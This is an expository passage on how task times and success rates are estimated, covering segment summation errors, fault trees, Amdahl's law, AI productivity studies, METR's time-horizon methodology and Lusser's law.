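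Similar errors affect segment times that people recall after the work, such as when technicians fill in timesheets at the end of the week. Roy and colleagues had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, without warning them that questions about time would follow. Their estimates for the three parts added up to about 19% too much, while their estimates for the whole session were about 15% too low. The whole session was longer than the three parts together because it included the instructions between them.

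The second experiment removed that complication by showing 54 students three short science videos without a break. Students who estimated the total first were about 4% too low. Those who first estimated each video gave totals about 16% too high. The sum of the separate estimates also differed from the estimated total, even though each student gave both moments apart. In a third experiment, with 59 students, the sum and the estimated total agreed. Roy and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which unpacking had no effect on predictions.

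A sum of guesses can still be too low if people give the most likely time for each part instead of the average. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen call this mistake the summation fallacy in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

People judging risks also have trouble noticing what is missing from a list. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes, and those into more detailed causes. Engineers use fault trees for systems whose failures are too rare to study directly, and an incomplete tree leaves out part of the risk.

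Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice such gaps with a tree of reasons why a car fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the design and results. Ninety-three students saw six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each. Another 29 students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition system and mischief. Its instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

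The students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under three branches that the shorter tree left out. The 29 students who saw the shorter tree should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. They assigned most of the difference to the battery, fuel and engine branches. A third group of 26 students, whose tree left out the battery, fuel and engine branches instead, put 22.7% under "all other problems", compared with the 61.1% expected from the full-tree answers.

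Professional car mechanics with about 15 years of experience also underestimated the missing causes. The 16 who saw the shorter tree put 21.5% under "all other problems", while the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people. Their figures suggest that experience helped somewhat more than this, though the groups were small. The mechanics reached about half of the implied share, and students with the same tree reached less than a third. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject still made the error, but a smaller one.

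The implied shares come from other people's judgements, not records of actual breakdowns, so the experiment measures consistency between groups rather than accuracy. Unclear categories could also explain part of the difference, since someone might reasonably put a corroded cable under "battery" when they see no branch for the starting system. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* separated this effect from the difficulty of thinking of unlisted causes, and found that both contributed but that the difficulty was the broader problem.

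In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely. The incomplete list thus lowered their estimate of the whole risk, just as omitting a segment lowers a calculated failure rate. Planners often add a line for "everything else" to cover omissions. The experiments suggest that this line will be far too small if planners set its size by looking at the list. Records of past runs are a better guide.

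### Correcting the sum with a few whole runs

The most practical remedy is to time some complete runs and compare them with the sum of the measured parts:

whole-to-parts ratio = average end-to-end time / sum of the segment times

Suppose the database team completes three full restorations, which take 88, 95 and 102 minutes. The average is 95 minutes, while the measured segments add up to 70, so the ratio is 95 / 70, or about 1.36. If the segments of another restoration add up to 100 minutes, the corrected estimate is 136 minutes. The ratio allows for forgotten segments, gaps and unrealistic conditions together, so the team doesn't need to identify each error.

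This is a measured version of what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting from how long similar work took rather than from a plan of the present work. *Planning Fallacy* describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was also when they remembered finishing similar work, so a prediction based on their past work would have been right.

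Project Ernestine provides some evidence that a ratio can carry over between closely related tasks, because the model's predictions were too short by about the same percentage on both workstations. A ratio calculated from the old workstation and applied to the new one would have removed nearly all of the average error. Experienced operators handled the same kinds of call on both workstations, so this was a favourable case.

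Three runs give only a rough ratio. If restoration times follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the average in the example is about 78 to 112 minutes, so the ratio could be from 1.1 to 1.6. Leaving out slow or censored runs will also make the correction too small.

A delay that stays the same length should be corrected by adding it to the estimate, not by multiplying the estimate by a ratio. If the only error is the 20-minute approval, the ratio is 90 / 70, or about 1.29. Multiplying by that ratio gives 270 minutes for a restoration whose steps add up to 210, when the real time is 230, and 18 minutes for one whose steps add up to 14, when the real time is 34. Comparing complete runs of different lengths with the sums of their steps can show which kind of error is present, because a fixed delay leaves the same gap in every run, while timing every step under easy conditions leaves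 a larger gap in longer runs.

People most need the ratio for tasks that are impractical to run from end to end, but they can't measure it on those tasks, so they have to take it from shorter ones. Longer tasks may involve more handovers, waiting and repeated work per hour of measured segments, in which case the estimate would still be too low.

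## How gains on single segments carry over to the whole

Segment times also show how much faster a whole task would be if one part of it became faster. The whole task usually speeds up by a much smaller percentage than that part, because the other parts take as long as before.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a task takes time T and one segment accounts for a fraction f of it. If that segment becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, it takes fT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

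speed-up of the whole = T / ((1 − f)T + fT/s) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is **Amdahl's law**, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors does little to speed up a program when part of it has to run on one processor. As s grows, f/s approaches zero, so the speed-up approaches a limit of 1 / (1 − f).

In the database example, the copy takes 30 of the 70 minutes, so f is about 0.43.

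| Speed of the copy | Copy, minutes | Whole task, minutes | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 15 | 55 | 1.27 |
| 10 times faster | 3 | 43 | 1.63 |
| 100 times faster | 0.3 | 40.3 | 1.74 |
| Instant | 0 | 40 | 1.75 |

Doubling the speed of the 30-minute copy saves 15 minutes, but going from ten times faster to instant saves only three. By then the longest step is reapplying the changes, which takes 15 minutes, so halving that time would save more than making the copy instant.

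The fraction f must be a share of the whole task's elapsed time. If the team left out the manager's 20-minute approval, the task actually takes 90 minutes and the faster copy cuts it to 63, a speed-up of 1.43. When segments overlap, f is a share of the critical path. Keying made up 6% of that path on NYNEX's old workstation, so even instant keying would have made calls only about 6% faster.

### What the law leaves out

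Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one segment leaves the others unchanged, but a faster step may need more checking. If the team has to spend 12 minutes verifying each fast copy, the restoration takes 55 minutes instead of 43, and 27 minutes of verification brings it back to the original 70. The extra work may also fall on someone else. According to Scientific American, some open-source software projects have reported more low-quality submissions written with AI, which take up their core developers' time.

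Faster work can also create a queue at the next step. Suppose one reviewer can check 12 documents a day on average and receives 10. If the gaps between arrivals and the checking times both follow exponential distributions, a document spends an average of 1 / (12 − 10), or half a day, waiting and being checked. At 11 documents a day the average is 1 / (12 − 11), or a full day, so 10% more work doubles the delay. At 15 a day the backlog grows by three documents a day, and after 20 working days it amounts to five days of reviewing.

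People may also do different work once a step takes less time. A team that can copy a backup in three minutes might copy the five most recent ones and keep the best. It then spends 15 minutes copying and saves 15 minutes instead of 27, though it may get a better database.

### Time saved in conversations with an AI model

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used the company's own model, Claude, to examine 100,000 conversations with users. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. The tasks averaged about 90 minutes without AI, and the estimated time saving was about 80%, which makes a task five times faster.

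Both times are guesses. In a test on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. The test did not cover estimates of how long people take with AI.

A more serious problem is work done outside the conversation. Anthropic notes that its method cannot measure the time people spend checking Claude's answers, finishing them or continuing in another session. A 90-minute task with an 80% saving takes 18 minutes. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the total is 48 minutes and the task is 1.9 times faster instead of five. Randomised trials have typically found smaller savings than Claude's estimates. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one case where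 AI made people slower, though it adds that older models may explain part of the difference. When a later Anthropic report took account of how often Claude succeeds, the company's productivity estimate fell by half, according to The Decoder.

Speeding up one task also speeds up the whole job by a smaller factor. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If that work became five times faster and nothing else did, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.77 + 0.046), or 1.23. However fast coding became, the limit would be 1.30. Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy instead multiplies the logarithm of each task's speed-up by the task's share of working time, then adds the results to get the logarithm of the overall speed-up. For coding alone, this gives 5^0.23, or 1.45, and there is no limit. This method is suitable if extra code can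 partly replace other work, while Amdahl's law is suitable if every product needs coding, testing and meetings in fixed proportions.

Both calculations also assume that people would have done the same tasks without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses Anthropic's definition of time savings, dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it for each person each day. This ratio overstates the gain if people would have skipped some of the day's tasks without AI.

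### From written code to released software

Software development has several stages, so researchers can compare the gain at the first with the gain at the last. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' weekly output changed.

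The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 17.3 times as many |
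| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 1.3 times |

The last column adds the effects of the separate generations, which the researchers measured partly on different developers. Its figure for releases leaves out the agents that work alone, because they cannot release software.

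Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the work it receives with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and any value below 1 means that an unlimited supply of one input gives only a limited gain. If human effort at a stage stays fixed while the incoming work grows by a factor A, the stage's output grows by a factor of

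(θ/A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the sensitivity of the stage's output to a small increase in incoming work. If 1% more incoming work gives 0.5% more output, θ is 0.5. Doubling the incoming work then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

The decline fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because AI tools may write more lines for the same job and developers may put more into each release instead of releasing more often. The release figures also exclude most of the developers, who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. The increases are averages of each developer's percentage change, so less active developers have a large influence. Agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

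Developers may also adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. That is too small to account for the 109%, but about as large as the effect on releases.

Evidence from outside GitHub also suggests that much of the extra work has not reached users. The number of new applications rose in most of the four marketplaces the study examined, but the total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The new applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

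Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from a pattern in the output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports one observed directly at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

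Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.

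The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while its reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written took about 3% less time from the first commit to submission, but 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

The delays later shortened, but only because the company changed its review process. The 90th-percentile completion time for pull requests rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell again in early 2026. For pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer, that time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The share of pull requests with such a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

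The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But that measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. The increase in pull requests therefore means more work of the same quality only if automated review catches what the human reviewers would have caught.

### When removing a bottleneck helps more

A segment's share of working time can also understate how much the whole task would gain from speeding it up. In the database example, the manager's approval might take one minute of work, but the restoration waits 20 minutes for it. That minute is 1.4% of the 71 minutes of work, so Amdahl's law applied to working time predicts a gain of about 1.4% from automating the approval. But the restoration would take 70 minutes instead of 90, a speed-up of 1.29.

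The difference can be larger when many jobs pass through the same steps. Suppose the company restores databases for customers all day, with one technician at each of the five steps. The copy takes 30 minutes, so the team can finish only two restorations an hour. If the copy becomes ten times faster, the 15-minute step becomes the slowest, and the team can finish four an hour. Output doubles, whereas the law limits the speedup for a single restoration to 1.75 times. If the team had sped up the 15-minute step instead, output would have stayed at two an hour.

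Code review may be such a step at the company that He and colleagues studied. If so, a reliable way to automate it could be worth more than the hours reviewers spend on it.

In the model of Demirer and colleagues, if two tools raise output by the same factor at different stages, the one that acts closer to the finished product has the larger effect on it, because fewer human stages follow. This is another reason to look beyond working time. Agents that work alone act closer to the finished product than autocomplete does. They raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, probably because they submit pull requests themselves.

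Reorganising the work can bring further gains. Anthropic notes that individual firms have historically made their largest productivity gains by restructuring their operations around a new technology, and its estimates cannot predict such changes.

### Gains in success rates

AI assistance may also make people more likely to complete a task, but gains on single steps can be hard to detect in the success rate for the whole task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading AI models.

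Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (rate ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

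The two results are compatible. The estimate of 1.42 lies well inside the first interval, and the second interval includes 1, the value for no effect. With only nine completions in total, two more by people with AI would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

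The pooled analysis drew on many more successes, including those on tasks outside the core sequence. To complete the sequence, a person had to succeed at all three core tasks, so help with an easier one made little difference to anyone who failed a harder one. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all except the final completion of one core task. The pooled model's estimate for the core sequence itself was a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

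Neither figure predicts how much AI would help someone carry out the whole process in practice, because the participants did the tasks separately and the models date from mid-2025. Multiplying the per-task gains would also be a mistake. For three tasks, the product is 1.42³, or about 2.9, but this is the gain for the whole sequence only if AI raises each task's success rate, given success on the earlier tasks, by a factor of 1.42.

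## How long a task is taken to be in AI evaluations

Anthropic's estimates of time savings began with a guess at how long a person would need for each task. Time horizons begin with the same quantity, but METR tries to measure it by paying people to do the tasks. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Because time horizons depend directly on the human times, every time horizon would double if METR had recorded every task as twice as long, even with no change in what the agents did.

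### Why evaluators use human time

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and AI models now quickly reach the top of each benchmark. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore used the time a task takes a person as a single scale for models of very different ability. Their 170 tasks range from picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds, to software projects that take up to 30 hours.

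AI models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success. The wide range of task lengths makes such a close fit easier to get, since even a weak model does better on three-second questions than on eight-hour projects.

*The latest AI scaling graph* objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty, and one of Kwa and colleagues' own experiments supports the objection. They changed a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents by making the file names meaningless and the question less specific. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. Human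 time is therefore a poor guide for comparing the difficulty of two particular tasks, although it is a reasonable one over a wide range of tasks.

### How METR times a task

Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. The people who attempt them, whom METR calls baseliners, are professionals in these fields with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

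Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives further details from the paper that introduced HCAST. METR recruited the baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, and 140 people made 563 attempts. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person to complete it also received the full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

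An attempt counts towards a task's length only if it reaches the target score without breaking the rules, for example by using a forbidden AI tool. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful attempts but give two different totals for all attempts. In the main text, they count 558 attempts across HCAST and RE-Bench, a success rate of 51%. In the appendix, they count about 460 on HCAST alone, a success rate of 62%.

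METR times the shortest tasks and some of the longest differently from the rest. For 66 single-step tasks of 30 seconds or less, its own employees answered questions in a special web application, because the usual system adds several seconds or more to each attempt. The timer excluded time spent reading the general instructions. The long tasks are from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems with no natural finish. Baseliners worked for a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR records that time limit as the length of every RE-Bench task. An AI agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

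For other tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. Suppose three people complete a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours. The geometric mean is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5 hours, while the arithmetic mean is 11 / 3, or about 3.7 hours. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because the times are roughly lognormal and because this mean predicts the models' success better.

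The geometric mean of a lognormal distribution is its median, so adding geometric means causes the same problem as adding medians. Suppose a task has two consecutive parts, each of which takes 1, 2 or 8 hours with equal probability. The geometric means add up to 5.0 hours, but the expected total is 7.3 hours.

Kwa and colleagues do not report, in the paper or its appendices, calculating any task's length by adding up timed parts. The single-step tasks resemble small pieces of a programmer's work, but METR treats each as a separate task. If no baseliner has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate can draw on the measured lengths of similar tasks and on quality-assurance runs, in which someone checks that the task works but doesn't follow the strict timing rules. An estimator may still add up imagined stages, and so make the errors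 people make when they estimate that way.

### Estimated lengths for the longest tasks

In the 2025 paper, 21 HCAST tasks had estimated rather than measured lengths. Estimates are much more common among long tasks, and their share of those tasks has grown. The original collection had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and six of them had measured times. In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, of which only five had measured times. The time horizons of the most capable models depend most on these long tasks.

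METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines the accuracy of both measured and estimated task lengths. It uses tasks that several people completed to find how much successful times vary, and it compares estimates with measured times on tasks that were estimated before anyone completed them. About 80% of single successful attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. Given the variation METR found, averaging four successful attempts narrows the 80% range to a factor of about 1.6.

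The factor of four may be too favourable for the tasks that rely on estimates. METR could check an estimate only if someone later completed the task. Some tasks still have estimates because nobody managed to complete them, and those estimates could be less accurate.

Random errors also tend to make the longest recorded lengths too long. Suppose 20 tasks each take four hours, and a researcher estimates their lengths with the error that METR found. The researcher will estimate that about two of them take more than 15 hours. An agent that completes those two then gets credit for very long tasks, which raises its time horizon.

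METR tried two corrections. First, it reduced every task length above eight hours to eight, which lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Second, it added more random error to the lengths, recorded how the time horizon changed, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the time horizon if the lengths had no error. This reduced the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. That figure is very uncertain, because adding the same amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the time horizon. METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

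The 80% time horizon, by contrast, is probably too low. When the recorded length of a hard task is too short, agents that fail it appear to be failing a short task, which lowers the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would raise 80% time horizons by about 20%.

The error in time estimates can also vary with task length. Annotators estimated how long each repair would take in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners do four repairs labelled as taking under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two repairs labelled as taking one to four hours took between two and three hours, as predicted.

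If labels are too short only for easy tasks, they reduce the time horizons of weak models but not of strong ones, which makes progress look faster than it is. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest the labels as a possible reason for the difference. Only six repairs were baselined, which is too few to show how much of the difference the labels explain.

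### How METR's choices affect the time horizon

A choice that lengthens the recorded tasks also lengthens the time horizon.

| Choice | Recorded lengths | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out failed attempts | Shorter | Lower |
| Using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean | Shorter | Lower |
| Hiring people who do not know the project | Longer | Higher |
| Giving people tasks outside their speciality | Longer | Higher |
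| Hiring unusually skilled people | Shorter | Lower |
| Paying by the hour | Probably longer | Probably higher |
| Paying a bonus for speed | Probably shorter | Probably lower |

Leaving out failures affects long tasks most, because often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed at them. Suppose a fourth person attempts the task that took the others 1, 2 and 8 hours, and gives up after 10. METR's rule still gives a length of 2.5 hours. Counting the fourth attempt as a 10-hour success would raise the geometric mean to 3.6 hours.

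Kwa and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that many failures had little to do with the task's length. Some baseliners lacked the necessary expertise, and others seemed to get bored or were perhaps interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged people to give up early or guess quickly so they could move to a task they expected to earn more from. Treating all these failures as censored runs would make some tasks look longer than they are, because the usual method assumes that people stop for reasons unrelated to their progress.

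The baseliners' lack of context has the opposite effect. When METR gave its contractors real problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes. There were only four such comparisons, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is clear.

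The AI models' results on these problems were closer to what the contractors' times would predict than to what the maintainers' times would. A maintainer could finish the easiest problem, adding simple comments to ten files, in five minutes. A contractor needed 93 minutes, and the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. METR therefore advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's work an AI agent can replace needs the employee's times, which may be much shorter.

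METR's tasks require less background knowledge than its own software problems, so the gap should be smaller for them. But in recordings of 50 attempts, baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Kwa and colleagues think the baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the recorded task lengths too short for a typical engineer. The same lengths would be too long for top engineers at AI companies, who would be faster than the baseliners.

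In a note written nine months after the paper, METR estimated that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Using the arithmetic mean would alone raise the average times by about 25%. The estimate doesn't include the much larger gap between contractors' and maintainers' times.

### The dispute over the baselines

Witkin argues that METR's data on how long tasks take humans are too poor to support any conclusion about the speed of AI progress. His three main objections are that METR paid people by the hour, that it relied on a few people from its own network, and that those people knew too little about the tasks.

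The first objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose a baseliner earns $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, and the bonus for being fastest is $320. Finishing in three hours instead of five costs $160 in pay, so hurrying is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning the bonus by at least 50 percentage points. On these figures, Witkin is right that most people would earn more by working slowly. But baseliners who can start another paid task at once don't lose the $160, and Kwa and colleagues report that people did hurry on to other tasks. It is unknown how much the pay scheme lengthened the successful attempts.

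Witkin is right that a few people from one network cannot represent all engineers. His prediction that confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous may be true for a single task, but errors partly cancel across many tasks. When ErnestScribbler allowed for these errors, the intervals around the time horizons widened by only 14%. Allowing for them this way cannot correct for a bias that affects all the baseliners.

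The third objection is the strongest, and METR largely accepts it. In describing its method, METR acknowledges that the recorded task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because baseliners have much less context than people who do similar work in their jobs.

One of the readers who replied to Witkin on Transformer, the website that published his article, argued that the graph still contains some evidence, and that Witkin should state how different baseliners would change the results so that someone could test his prediction. The reader also noted that METR had found similar trends in other fields. Witkin answered that many of the task lengths in those fields are annotators' guesses and that the tasks are similarly unrealistic, so those trends provide little independent support. In his view, the graph should not change anyone's opinion about how fast AI is improving.

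Another reader argued that the growth rate matters more than the exact lengths. Kwa and colleagues similarly calculate that, starting from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes, halving every time horizon would delay the date at which AI reaches one month of human work by about 0.6 years, while halving the growth rate would delay it by 4.8 years.

This reply works only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. Witkin expects specialists to save more time on long tasks, which would make the true growth slower. METR answers in a note that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so an error that changes with length would have little effect on the long-term trend. This holds for moderate errors. For example, a factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the recorded lengths were five times too long for the longest tasks, and the error shrank steadily to nothing for the shortest, the true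 lengths would span 11 doublings and the doubling time would be about 21% longer.

Recent growth in time horizons is less certain. A rise from two hours to eight looks like two doublings, but it is only one if the tasks recorded as eight hours really take four. The METR note raises the same concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured times.

Critics and METR also have to consider how reliable people are. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for AI models. They expected about eight hours, because they paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task, but the result was about 1.5 hours. By August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes on the original tasks.

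Taken literally, this means that GPT-5 was more reliable than skilled professionals at tasks of around two hours. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up. That is plausible, but it weakens any comparison between human and AI success rates on these tasks. For a better comparison, METR would need to record why each attempt ended and pay people to persist.

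### Summed length and connected work

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent sixty unrelated questions, each of which takes a person one minute. METR would treat them the way it treats its example of 1,000 separate mathematics problems, and count them as a one-minute task done sixty times.

Calling a set of sixty one-minute questions a one-hour task would produce a misleading time horizon. If an agent answers each question correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all sixty right in about 55% of attempts. It would appear to have a time horizon of just over an hour without ever having done more than a minute of connected work. Scoring the share of correct answers would be even more misleading, because the agent would average 99% however many questions the set contained. The evaluator could then make the time horizon as long as they liked by adding questions.

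The **summed length** of a task is the time one person needs to do all its parts in succession. The **length of connected work** is the time along its longest chain of parts that depend on one another, which is the critical path measured in human time. The two can be equal or very different:

| Task | Summed length | Connected work |
|---|---|---|
| Answer sixty unrelated one-minute questions | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
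| Read a report for 30 minutes, then answer sixty one-minute questions about it | 90 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Do sixty one-minute steps, each of which needs the previous result | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

Sixty people could finish the work on the report in 31 minutes, but each would have to read the whole report, so together they would spend 31 hours on a job that one person could do in an hour and a half. Whether a task can be split therefore depends partly on how much each new worker has to learn. METR's definition excludes only work that someone could trivially split into independent pieces, so whether it excludes cases like this one is a matter of judgement.

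The time it takes to learn a task also makes it risky to estimate a long task's length by adding up separate baselines. Suppose an evaluator divides a project into twelve parts and finds that new baseliners need ten minutes for each, or two hours in total. If they spend 25% to 75% of that time on instructions and submission, as METR's baseliners did on short tasks, 30 to 90 minutes of the total is overhead. One person doing the whole project would not have to repeat most of it, so the total could be too long. But it could also be too short if it uses geometric means or leaves out the work of joining the parts.

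The difference between the total length of separate tasks and the length of one connected task matters most when people extend the trend to months. Kwa and colleagues define a month as 167 working hours. A programmer who repairs 80 unrelated faults in two hours each has worked for almost a month, but none of those tasks is longer than two hours. Real projects that take months also usually involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained and none involves repeated exchanges with a person. For this reason, according to the METR note, there is no right answer to whether an AI agent with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or would have to do the job completely alone.

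## Multiplying segment success rates

When a task fails if any step fails, each added step lowers the chance of finishing, even if every step is very reliable. Engineers encountered this problem in the Second World War, when products with many parts often failed although each part was high quality.

### Lusser's law

One such product was the V-1, a German missile. The first ten all failed, either exploding at launch or coming down early in the English Channel, as Høyland and Rausand recount in *A brief history of reliability* (1994). Robert Lusser analysed the missile and derived the rule now called **Lusser's law**. If a system works only when all its components work, and the components fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs:

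R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Accounts of Lusser's role differ. Høyland and Rausand describe him as a mathematician who joined as a consultant, while the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* says he worked on the V-1 testing programme at Peenemünde in 1941. He later worked on reliability for the US Army.

The law explains how a missile made of reliable parts can be unreliable. If 1,000 components each work 99.9% of the time, all of them work together only 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require each component to fail no more than about once in 9,500 uses. Improving only the weakest part is not enough either. In the database example, the copy is the least reliable step, at 0.90, but a perfect copy would raise the success rate of the whole restoration only from 0.75 to 0.83.

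### The exact rule and the estimate

A similar formula holds whether or not the steps are independent. It is called the **chain rule**:

P(all n steps succeed) = p₁ × q₂ × q₃ × … × qₙ

Here p₁ is the success rate of the first step, and each q is the conditional success rate of a later step, as in the count of 1,000 restorations.

The product estimate uses the stand-alone rates p₂, p₃ and so on instead. This is safe if the steps are independent and the separate tests reproduce the conditions of a real run. Otherwise, the estimate is right only if the differences between the stand-alone rates and the rates in a real run happen to cancel.

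People use the estimate because conditional rates take a lot of work to measure. If each of a task's twenty steps has a conditional success rate of 0.95, only about 38 of 100 full runs reach the last step and test it. Testing that step separately gives 100 trials with much less work, but it may measure something other than the conditional rate.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even if nobody knows how the steps affect one another, their success rates put limits on the success rate of the whole:

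- It is at least p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − n + 1, or 0 if that sum is negative.
- It is at most the lowest single rate.

If each step's rate holds across all the runs, the five steps fail 20, 50, 100, 80 and 30 times in 1,000 restorations, a total of 280 failures. In the worst case, each failure falls in a different restoration, so 280 restorations fail and 720 succeed. In the best case, all the failures fall within the 100 restorations where the copy fails, so 900 succeed. The true success rate is therefore between 0.72 and 0.90.

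The product estimate, 0.75, is close to the lower limit because infrequent failures rarely coincide by chance. With these rates, dependence between the steps could lower the whole-task success rate by at most about 3 percentage points or raise it by up to 15.

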